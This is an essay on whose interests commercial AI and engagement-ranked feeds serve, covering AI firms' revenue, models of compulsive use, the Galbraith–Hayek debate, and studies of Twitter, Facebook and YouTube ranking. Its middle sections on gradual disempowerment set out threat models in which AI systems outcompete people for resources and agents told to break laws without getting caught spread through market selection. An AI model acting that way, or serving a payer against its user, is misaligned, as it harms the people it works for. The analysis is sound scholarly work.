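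Advertisers can check what they get much more easily than users can. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) says most of OpenAI's ad campaigns now charge by the click or aim for a measured outcome. Advertisers can also connect their own sales records to see whether people who saw an ad then bought something. The announcement reports that one online shop earned three times what it spent on ads. It also says that users' trust has stayed strong, but gives no figure. A user who bought the wrong software on a chatbot's advice has no comparable record to check. OpenAI says ads are labelled and separate from the answers, and don't influence them. If so, advertisers are paying to appear beside the advice, not to change it. But a company that can measure results precisely for advertisers and only roughly for users will find it easier to improve advertisers' results.

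### Who pays for AI now

Advertising brings in little of the revenue at the two largest independent AI developers. OpenAI's income from businesses overtook its income from consumers in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The company had started the year with 60% of its income coming from consumers and 40% from businesses, and had expected the two to be equal only at the end of the year. Advertising brought in close to $1 billion a year out of about $40 billion, or roughly 2.5%. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that most revenue came from sales to businesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026).

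The true share from businesses may be higher. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, but would be about $70 billion if the company counted sales through partners as Anthropic does, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Cloud customers are mostly businesses. If businesses account for all of the uncounted $20 billion and half of the other $50 billion, they pay about 64% of the total.

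Anthropic depends on businesses even more. Digital Today cites a rough outside estimate from early 2026 that 70 to 75% of its revenue comes from businesses and from developers who build on its models, and 10 to 15% from consumer subscriptions. Anthropic is now about as large as OpenAI. Its sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), although the difference in accounting makes the comparison less exact.

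Google and Meta also develop leading models, but most of their revenue comes from advertising. In 2024, it supplied about three-quarters of revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and nearly 98% at Meta, according to their annual reports. Those figures cover each company's whole business, not just AI, but both companies can use AI to support the advertising they already sell.

OpenAI hopes to earn far more from ads. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when it hopes to have 2.75 billion weekly users. That would be about $36 a year for each weekly user, compared with roughly $1 in August 2026. At the end of that month, OpenAI was well behind its 2026 target, with ads earning at an annual rate of $1 billion.

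For now, employers and software companies should be the paying customers whose wishes matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic, and there are signs that they already are. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business customers had moved from "tokenmaxxing" to watching what they get for their money. The Next Web explains this as companies no longer letting staff run up open-ended AI bills with nothing to show for them. OpenAI responded to these employers' concerns with lower prices and a model that does coding work more efficiently, though their staff, who weren't paying, may have been happy with the old arrangement.

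### The need for an audience

Defenders of the inheritance argument have a good reply, at least about advertising. Advertisers pay for access to users, and a chatbot that annoys or misleads its users will soon have fewer of them. OpenAI makes this point about itself, calling trust its "North Star". In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company adds that relevant options are valuable to people close to a decision, so an ad can serve both the user and the advertiser. Shahidi and colleagues also expect that doubts about whose interests a platform's agent serves could reduce demand for it.

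The reply holds when users notice that the service has got worse and have somewhere better to go. It is stronger when a company earns a lot from each user over time, because losing one then costs more. In the hotel example, if a user is worth $1,000 in future income, a 2% chance of losing her costs the company $20 on average, more than the $15 commission. So the growth in advertising that OpenAI hopes for would raise both what it could earn by steering users and what it would lose if they caught it and left.

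Even then, the company only has to keep users satisfied enough to stay, which takes little if every rival carries as many ads.

The reply is much weaker when the payer isn't buying an audience. The airline in the opening example already has the passenger's money, and she can't take her refund claim to a competitor's assistant. An employee usually can't replace the software an employer has chosen. The employer has some reason to care what staff think of it, since a tool they avoid wastes money, but it may also want things that staff don't, such as a record of how fast each of them works. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's income comes from selling to businesses, which an argument about advertisers and audiences doesn't cover.

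Both sides should agree that if a user pays for her own agent and takes it from site to site, the company supplying it has good reason to serve her, because she is the buyer and chooses its instructions. Shahidi and colleagues think such agents would be better aligned with users and could be unaffected by much of the advertising and nudging that works on people. But they note that a platform loses the chance to steer customers who bring their own agents. It may slow those agents down or limit what they can see, and eventually it might let people in only through its own agent.

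## The case that markets select for what sells and not for anyone's values

On a third view, commercial AI may not reliably serve anyone's wishes, including those of the company that runs it. The airline's chat assistant did serve the airline, which wanted to keep its cash. But a company can also misread its customers while trying to please them, or persuade people to buy things they would never otherwise have wanted. Competition can also push it into choices that neither it nor its rivals would make freely.

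### The host who refills the chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host therefore refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. An online platform is in the host's position. Even if it wants only to make its users happy, as Kleinberg and colleagues generously assume, it sees what they do and not how they feel about it.

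The user in their model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a post or video appeals to the impulsive side, she goes on to the next one without thinking. Her reflective side decides whether to open the app at all, but it can close the app only when the impulsive side has lost interest. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as her real ones. Then, on average,

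items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user's net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In these formulas, v is what an item is worth to her while she still wants to be there, and W is what she could have gained by spending the time elsewhere. After each item, q is the chance that her reflective side wants more, and p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", is the chance that her impulsive side carries on regardless. The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wanted, and the second covers the rest, when she gains nothing from each item and loses W.

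Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten items on average. The formulas give:

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tries small changes and keeps those that lengthen sessions would move the user from 10 items per session to 19. It would count every step as an improvement, even though her benefit fell by 90%. After one more step, she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts users to keep going) varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

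The platform could also have reached 19 items by finding content that she keeps wanting for longer. With p at 0 and q at about 0.947, she would still see 19 items, but her benefit would be 19 instead of 1. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone. A well-meaning outsider who re-ranked her feed with a browser plug-in would have the same trouble, because they would also have only her behaviour to go on.

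Moreish content isn't always bad, because people often still value on reflection what appeals to them on impulse. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The user is then best off when p is about 0.68, where she sees 12 items and gains 14.7. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.95, where she sees nearly 30 items and gains nothing. A company that kept raising p to increase engagement would therefore help her at first, but would eventually eliminate her gain.

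This model has only one platform, and a rival would change the result. The user knows roughly how much she will gain from a visit, so given a choice between an app with p at 0.9 and one with p at 0.5, she would take the second. That supports the inheritance argument as long as her reflective side chooses the app, but a late-night notification may leave that choice to impulse too. The problem should be mildest for software that people use to finish a task, such as fixing a bug, and worst for feeds and companion chatbots, which have no natural stopping point.

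If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, some changes that lengthen sessions should lower users' own ratings of the time they spent, and some of the heaviest users should quit abruptly instead of tapering off. If engagement were a good proxy for what users value, time and ratings would rise together. Companies can check this by asking users, and Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a little survey data would help distinguish use that people value from use they find hard to resist.

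Some contracts pay sellers for results, and the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* points out that these exist where results are easy to measure. Some airlines, for instance, pay for maintenance based on whether the aircraft can fly on schedule. A person paying $20 for an AI assistant can't negotiate such terms, and the seller controls the figures that would show whether the assistant had helped. The paper proposes intermediaries that would pool many users, interview them about what they hoped for, and pay the provider by results. But interview answers are another proxy, and providers could learn to influence them. The paper itself raises the possibility of repair shops bribing customers for good reviews.

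### Wants that sellers make

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user knows what she wants, but the platform fails to learn it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith raised a more basic doubt in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He wrote that if demons gave a man a craving every morning for silk shirts or orange squash, it would make sense to applaud anyone who found him the goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying the cravings only stirred the demons up, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

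Galbraith argued that as a society grows richer, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them, which he called the *dependence effect*. It can happen passively, when one household's new car makes the neighbours want one, or actively, through advertising. A later edition of his book puts American spending on advertising at about $110 billion in 1987. Nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, so Galbraith took the need for persuasion as a sign that a want isn't urgent. He concluded that a society that produces more may be no better off, because it has more wants to satisfy.

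This would undermine the inheritance argument even if every customer got exactly what she asked for. Her purchases would still reward the company that was best at getting her to ask for it.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepted that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought only the wants for food, shelter and sex were probably innate. But he argued that if learned wants didn't matter, literature would be worthless, since nobody wanted novels before there were any. His own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself", and schools deliberately try to give children such tastes.

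Hayek also argued that no producer can decide what people will want, because each is only one influence among many, including its competitors and the example of other consumers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some force if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants.

Hayek is right that the origin of a want doesn't settle its importance. A learned want can be worth satisfying, but his point doesn't tell us which ones are. A better test is whether people are glad to have the want once they know how they acquired it, as most readers of Austen are. A man who pays every month for an AI companion may be glad he started or may wish he never had, and his subscription doesn't show which.

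Hayek's point about competing influences depends on conditions that AI could change. In 1961, every reader of a magazine saw the same advertisement, and a competitor's might be on the next page. An assistant that remembers months of a user's conversations can make a suggestion in private, just as the user is deciding, and the user may ask the same assistant for a second opinion.

Hayek thought the example of other people would soon offset the harm even if each consumer heard from only one producer. Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk, similarly argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are flourishing. That protection is slow and requires the harm to be visible. It may work well against an assistant that keeps people up all night but poorly against one that makes them slightly too fond of its owner's products.

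A company could test the two views by switching off an assistant's promotions and suggestions for a random group of users for several months. A fall in demand would prove little, since demand for novels would also fall if nobody mentioned them. If Galbraith is right, the group without suggestions should be just as content and miss nothing. If Hayek is right, demand should stay fairly high because of other influences, and those who did acquire the new taste should say it was worth having. Much everyday use of AI would probably pass this test. People wanted to translate letters and fix spreadsheets before anyone sold them a chatbot, so these wants are closer to the hungry man's want for food.

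### When institutions stop needing people

Galbraith and Hayek both assumed that consumers have money to spend. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question how long that will last. They argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these institutions have needed people to function.

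Companies have needed workers, and workers' wages have paid for what companies sell. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or similar sources and have less need to listen to their citizens. Culture has been limited in a similar way, because ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities.

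If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power. Suppose two insurers each earn $10 million a year with human staff reviewing every claim. If one hands the reviews to AI, it earns $12 million and its rival earns $6 million. If both do, price competition leaves each with $8 million. Both would earn more if they both kept their reviewers, but each earns more by switching to AI, whatever the other does.

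Policyholders may well gain from this through lower premiums, which is the usual defence of competition. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when most employers make the same choice and the people who used to review claims no longer have wages to spend on insurance. They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

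*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, predicts that people will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with AI working alone. If the people using AI win because they are efficient, but their work expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, important work could drift away from human values while people still have the jobs.

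The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress halted for a long time, institutions would still need people to do some jobs.

### Nobody in charge

Jan Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* responds to some researchers who say a well-aligned AI would warn its user about all this and help her prevent it. He argues that her AI will be the product of a "complex socio-economic process" of companies, governments and markets, not a faithful personal representative running in her garage. That process shapes what the AI is aligned to, and the user's wishes are one of many influences on the result.

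This also counts against the view that the deployer's values win. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit argues that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves it more than controls it. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say over them. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually, since Charles I was beheaded. This objection weakens the historical parallel more than the claim about companies. A chief executive who gives up profit for a principle may lose customers to a competitor or lose the job, and the company then continues without following that principle.

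*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, describes this market selection as natural selection. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as there is variation, some way of passing traits on, and traits that affect how widely their carriers spread. AI meets all three conditions because developers build different systems, copy what works and drop what doesn't. Traits that help a system spread will therefore become common, whether or not anyone wants them. Hendrycks expects many of these traits to be "selfish", meaning that they spread a system at other people's expense, even if the system doesn't intend it.

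For example, one business might instruct its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more. Suppose 1% of agents are of the second kind, and their number grows by a fifth relative to the rest with each new generation of products. After 26 generations, they are the majority. But if fines and lost customers cost more than the extra options bring in, their share shrinks instead.

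Hanson's case for optimism is also a selection argument, in which customers do the selecting. Dog breeders have also selected for what customers want, and most dogs suit their owners well, but pugs often struggle to breathe. Customers don't select against harm that they can't see or that falls on somebody else. If Hendrycks's argument is right, fiercer competition will therefore weaken safeguards for outsiders before it weakens safeguards for paying customers.

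### Wages, property and votes

People who lost their wages would still have property and votes. Davidson argues that if AIs do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because making more copies is cheap. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. Davidson therefore expects wealth to become concentrated among a few people rather than be lost to humans altogether. If AI does what its developers intend, Davidson thinks all humans losing control is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power.

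That would answer the claim that AI ends up serving nobody, but it wouldn't help the inheritance argument much, because AI would follow the wishes of people with money to spend, and most users would have little.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts that even the owners of capital will keep their power. Millidge notes that Britain's industrialists started with far less wealth than its landowners and overtook them, because factories were more profitable than land and easier to expand. Suppose a landowner starts with 100 times an industrialist's wealth, but the landowner's wealth grows by 2% a year and the industrialist's by 15%. The industrialist catches up after about 38 years. By then the landowner is twice as rich as before but much less powerful, which is relative disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense.

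Just as landowners could have bought shares in factories, people could buy shares in AI. Kulveit replies that it is hard to own a bit of everything when the economy is changing so fast. Much also depends on whether the law lets AIs own property. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if it does, AIs will end up controlling all the capital. Davidson sees no reason for competition to push toward letting AIs own property, since an owner can let an AI invest freely and still keep the proceeds.

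Property rights also need a state to enforce them. Kulveit thinks the state would have to do more to protect property once people lived on investments and taxes on AI. Davidson answers that property already depends entirely on the state. Both are right, but the state's reasons for enforcing property rights could change. A government that seized its citizens' savings today would wreck the economy it taxes, while one funded by taxes on a few AI companies would lose less by doing so.

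Citizens could vote such a government out, and the record of oil states doesn't show that voters lose this power once the state has another source of income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it is only a partial test because it still taxes its workers. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people may well keep their property rights, partly because keeping humans alive would be very cheap for such a large economy. He said the loss of those rights was "definitely not a foregone conclusion".

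Kulveit and colleagues' own figures show that human work and spending still made up most of the American economy when they wrote. Their argument is a forecast, and it doesn't explain how today's chatbots behave. They suggest measurements that would show whether the forecast is coming true, including labour's share of national income, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

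Kulveit and colleagues and Davidson both expect labour's share of income to fall, so a fall would not show which side is right. They disagree about what happens next to the share of output that households buy. If that share holds up while wages shrink, people's purchasing power has outlasted their jobs, and the remaining question is how many people have any. If it keeps falling for decades, and the output households no longer buy goes into data centres and power plants that mostly serve other AI systems, Kulveit and colleagues are right. A few years of heavy investment would look the same at first, so the early figures will be hard to interpret.

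## Whether clicks on recommended content show what people value

Recommender systems have been learning from their users for longer than chatbots have. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) recounts that YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time. In 2016 Instagram and Twitter began ranking their feeds by predicted engagement instead of showing the newest posts first. If competition for customers leads companies to build those customers' values into their systems, a feed tuned for years on users' behaviour should contain roughly what they would ask for.

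### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users to test this. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter ("yes", "no" or "indifferent"). Many people took part more than once, so the study produced 1,730 pairs of feeds. On average, between two and three of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

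Earlier comparisons had found that ranked feeds contain more emotional posts than chronological ones. But people may like emotional posts and be unable to select them in a chronological feed, where they can choose whom to follow but not which of that person's tweets to see. Asking people about every tweet avoids this ambiguity.

The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

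| What participants reported | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

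The algorithm gave people only slightly more of what they said they wanted. If feeds vary along a bell curve, the typical engagement feed was better liked than about 52% of chronological feeds and angrier than about 68%. Participants liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen in chronological order, so the overall gain probably came from tweets about other things. A defender of the market can fairly say that the algorithm served people's tastes in sport or jokes but failed them on politics.

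Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and readers felt happier. But these differences came almost entirely from dropping tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Ranking tweets by what readers say they want may therefore give them a more pleasant feed that seldom challenges them.

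This drawback may be avoidable. Each tweet could score only 1, 0 or −1, so many tied, and Milli and colleagues had broken the ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side.

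The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged single tweets rather than a whole session on Twitter. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people choose whom to follow partly based on what the algorithm has shown them.

### Likes, reposts and replies

More recent data from the same platform, now called X, help to explain how a system trained on users' behaviour could pick political posts that users don't want. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users in autumn 2024 and asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values posts expressed. The researchers then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the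 ranking of those values in various sets of posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts the user follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |
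| Favoured by X's ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People follow, like and repost what matches their values, but they reply to almost anything, including posts they want to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X's 2023 documentation weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. In the newer code, the ratio is ten to one. X may therefore show a Democrat more of the posts she finds offensive if she keeps replying to correct them.

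Epstein and colleagues haven't tested that explanation by experiment, and their figures for users' own engagement come from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. A second sample again showed a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). People can also hold a value without wanting to read about it. Someone who cares deeply about her family may go to X for arguments about football. Milli and colleagues' direct question is therefore better evidence of what people want from a feed, though Epstein and colleagues' study better shows which kinds of behaviour mislead the algorithm.

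"Clicks" covers several kinds of behaviour, some of which are fairly good evidence of what people value. The company decides how much each kind counts.

### Whose clicks count

The company also decides, perhaps without meaning to, how much influence each *person* has. Some users like and share far more than others, so ranking content by these actions gives the most active users more influence over what everybody sees.

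D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested this on a news site they built. They showed lists of ten articles to 1,534 American participants. Each list covered one event in a contested area such as immigration or vaccination, and each article carried a label for its political leaning. Participants opened one article, then said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither. Their choices moved articles up or down the list for the next person.

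In the neutral setting, everyone saw the same ranking, and only clicks affected it. In the other setting, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each had their own ranking, and an article gained one point for a click alone and 101 points for a click followed by a like or a share. Left- and right-leaning readers here clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrist readers' choices hardly changed. Strongly right-wing articles had an average position of 7.7 out of ten in the shared list, but 3.2 in the list for right-leaning readers.

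Small differences between people are enough for the mechanism to work. In a preliminary experiment with 432 participants, about half of the most partisan readers liked or shared what they had opened, against 30–40% of the others. Under the 101-point rule, a strongly partisan reader adds about 51 points to an article on average, while a reader who likes or shares 35% of the time adds about 36. The articles partisans favour therefore move up the list, and readers with milder views on the same side find them near the top. Moving up one place makes an article about 9% more likely to get a click, so the first article in a list of ten is roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the last.

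A simulation seems to show the reverse. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) addresses why two kinds of YouTube study disagreed. Automated accounts that blindly followed recommendations saw more and more extreme videos. But studies of real people's browsing found that viewers mostly reached such videos from subscriptions or other websites, rather than through recommendations.

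Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated 600 users and 600 videos, from far left to far right. Extreme videos appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The simulated recommender suggested videos that similar users had watched. When users picked at random from its suggestions, as the automated accounts do, extreme videos became more common. For example, among users who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of suggestions grew from about 13% to 17% over twenty steps. When users chose according to their own tastes, they watched extreme videos no more often than if they had picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

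The people in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment also chose by their own tastes, so that doesn't explain why the two results differ. One difference is that the simulation has no likes or shares. Each view counts once, so enthusiasts' choices carry no more weight than anyone else's. The order of the suggestions also doesn't affect simulated viewers, whereas real readers favour the top of a list.

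The studies also measure against different baselines, so they can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same ranking. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader choosing freely from everything on offer would open extreme articles 20% of the time, a neutral ranking would lower this to 10%, and a ranking that rewards engagement would lower it to 12%. D'Ignazi and colleagues would compare the two rankings and report that rewarding engagement raised extreme reading by a fifth. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues would compare the engagement ranking with free choice and, by their definition, find that it reduced extreme reading.

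Neither result transfers directly to a real platform. D'Ignazi and colleagues changed personalisation and the engagement bonus together, and their own simulations suggest that personalisation had the larger effect. The bonus, worth a hundred clicks, was also very large, and participants had to open something. By contrast, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a test on a real platform, which Twitter ran on about two million users. The test found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but it found no evidence that ranking amplified extreme groups.

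The simulation also can't show whether people value what they watch, because it assumes that they do. Each simulated user has one fixed set of tastes and acts on it, whereas a real viewer may watch something and regret it.

### Time people would rather not have spent

The plainest evidence that people like ranked feeds is that they spend less time on unranked ones. During the 2020 American election, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that the change substantially cut their time on the platforms. Cunningham and colleagues put the average fall over three months at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

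The chronological feeds weren't clearly better for anybody. They contained more political posts on both platforms and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. One likely reason for this rise is that modern ranking systems also demote low-quality posts, and a chronological feed loses some of that protection.

People used Facebook more with its ranking. This could be because the ranking made the product better, as an economist who trusts revealed preferences would say, or because it made the product more tempting, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of the party guest and the potato chips. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how much time people meant to spend.

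Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this in *Digital Addiction* (2022). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and installed an app on their phones that recorded screen time. The study covered time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

One randomly chosen group could use the app to set daily limits for themselves. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it on the spot. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature. This is unusually convincing evidence of what people prefer on reflection, because they valued the limits enough to give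 up money for them and then lived with them.

A second treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps therefore makes people use them more later.

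Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in a model. Limits directly remove about 22 minutes of unplanned use. Less use now also weakens the habit, so in the long run perfect self-control would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the time participants spent on these apps.

Participants varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a later paper on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Many people were using their phones about as much as they wanted to. People can also overuse something that still benefits them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Americans lose about $20 billion a year to unplanned use, while estimates of the benefit they get from a single large platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

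The 31% estimate relies on a model's assumptions about how habits fade and on data from volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, before short videos became common in many feeds. When Allcott and colleagues adjusted their sample to resemble American adults more closely, the estimate rose. More important here, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. It includes time in web browsers and time spent looking at friends' photographs, and some people would overuse a chronological feed too. It does show that time spent overstates what people want, by about a third of the total among these participants, so a company that uses time as its proxy will count all of those 48 minutes as satisfaction.

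### Why platforms look beyond clicks

A good defense of the market view is that people who feel an app wastes their time will eventually use it less, so a company that wants to keep them has to care about more than the next click. Cunningham and colleagues collected the best evidence for this from a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. They distinguish engagement from *retention*, which is whether users keep coming back.

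For a random group of users, Facebook once removed some of the terms in its ranking formula that push down low-quality posts, chiefly clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube also saw the short-term effect reverse when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

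In both cases, the risk of losing users was enough to make the company give them what they would probably have asked for, even without regulation or generosity.

But the companies had to wait for these results, and experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A two-week test of YouTube's change would probably have counted against it, and a one-month test at Facebook would have favoured removing the protection against clickbait. Platforms also keep some users out of new features for six to twelve months to measure slower effects, but even that might have been too short for Facebook to see the damage. A company with a bad feed loses out to competitors only as fast as users leave, and a manager with a quarterly target may never find out that the feed is driving them away.

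Platforms also survey users directly. They might ask a few users whether a post was worth their time, then use software to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such predictions in some form. Several reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, although other surveys were not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of this link, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' accounts.

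The predictions are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Platforms can observe clicks directly, however. Even a company that wanted to follow its users' considered preferences would therefore know much less about those preferences than about users' habits.

Surveys also depend on the company's judgement, because staff choose the wording and the wording strongly affects the answers. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If they are right, the choice may have been sensible, but the survey was partly a way to justify a decision staff had already made.

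Some of the improvements seem to require little sacrifice. Facebook users give negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. When the company used actions such as closing a post to predict what people would dislike, and ranked posts accordingly, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% rarer. Milli and colleagues also cite a recent experiment by Piccardi and others that moved hostile political posts further down people's Twitter feeds without changing how much they liked and shared posts. D'Ignazi and colleagues describe a browser-extension experiment in which moving such posts down made people feel less hostile to their political opponents, while moving them up made people more hostile.

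If calmer feeds reduce engagement so little, it is odd that companies haven't done more to offer them. They may not know how small the loss is, or calmer feeds may reduce time spent more than they reduce likes and shares. Allcott and colleagues suggest another reason. People stay on a social network because others are there, so a few networks hold most users' attention and have less reason to compete on how well they treat people.

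Deeper effects on users' lives barely show up in the data. Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking, which it presented as favouring "meaningful social interactions", made no detectable difference to general well-being in a survey of 100,000 people. Ranking changes usually move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. These small average effects could hide a large effect on a small group. A dieting video that is harmless to most viewers may harm someone with an eating disorder. A company that relies on averages would have trouble identifying that person in its data, even if it wanted to help.

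### A reminder that few teenagers switched on

Lawsuits over social media and children have made some of these decisions public. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues note that this was the first of thousands of pending lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial.

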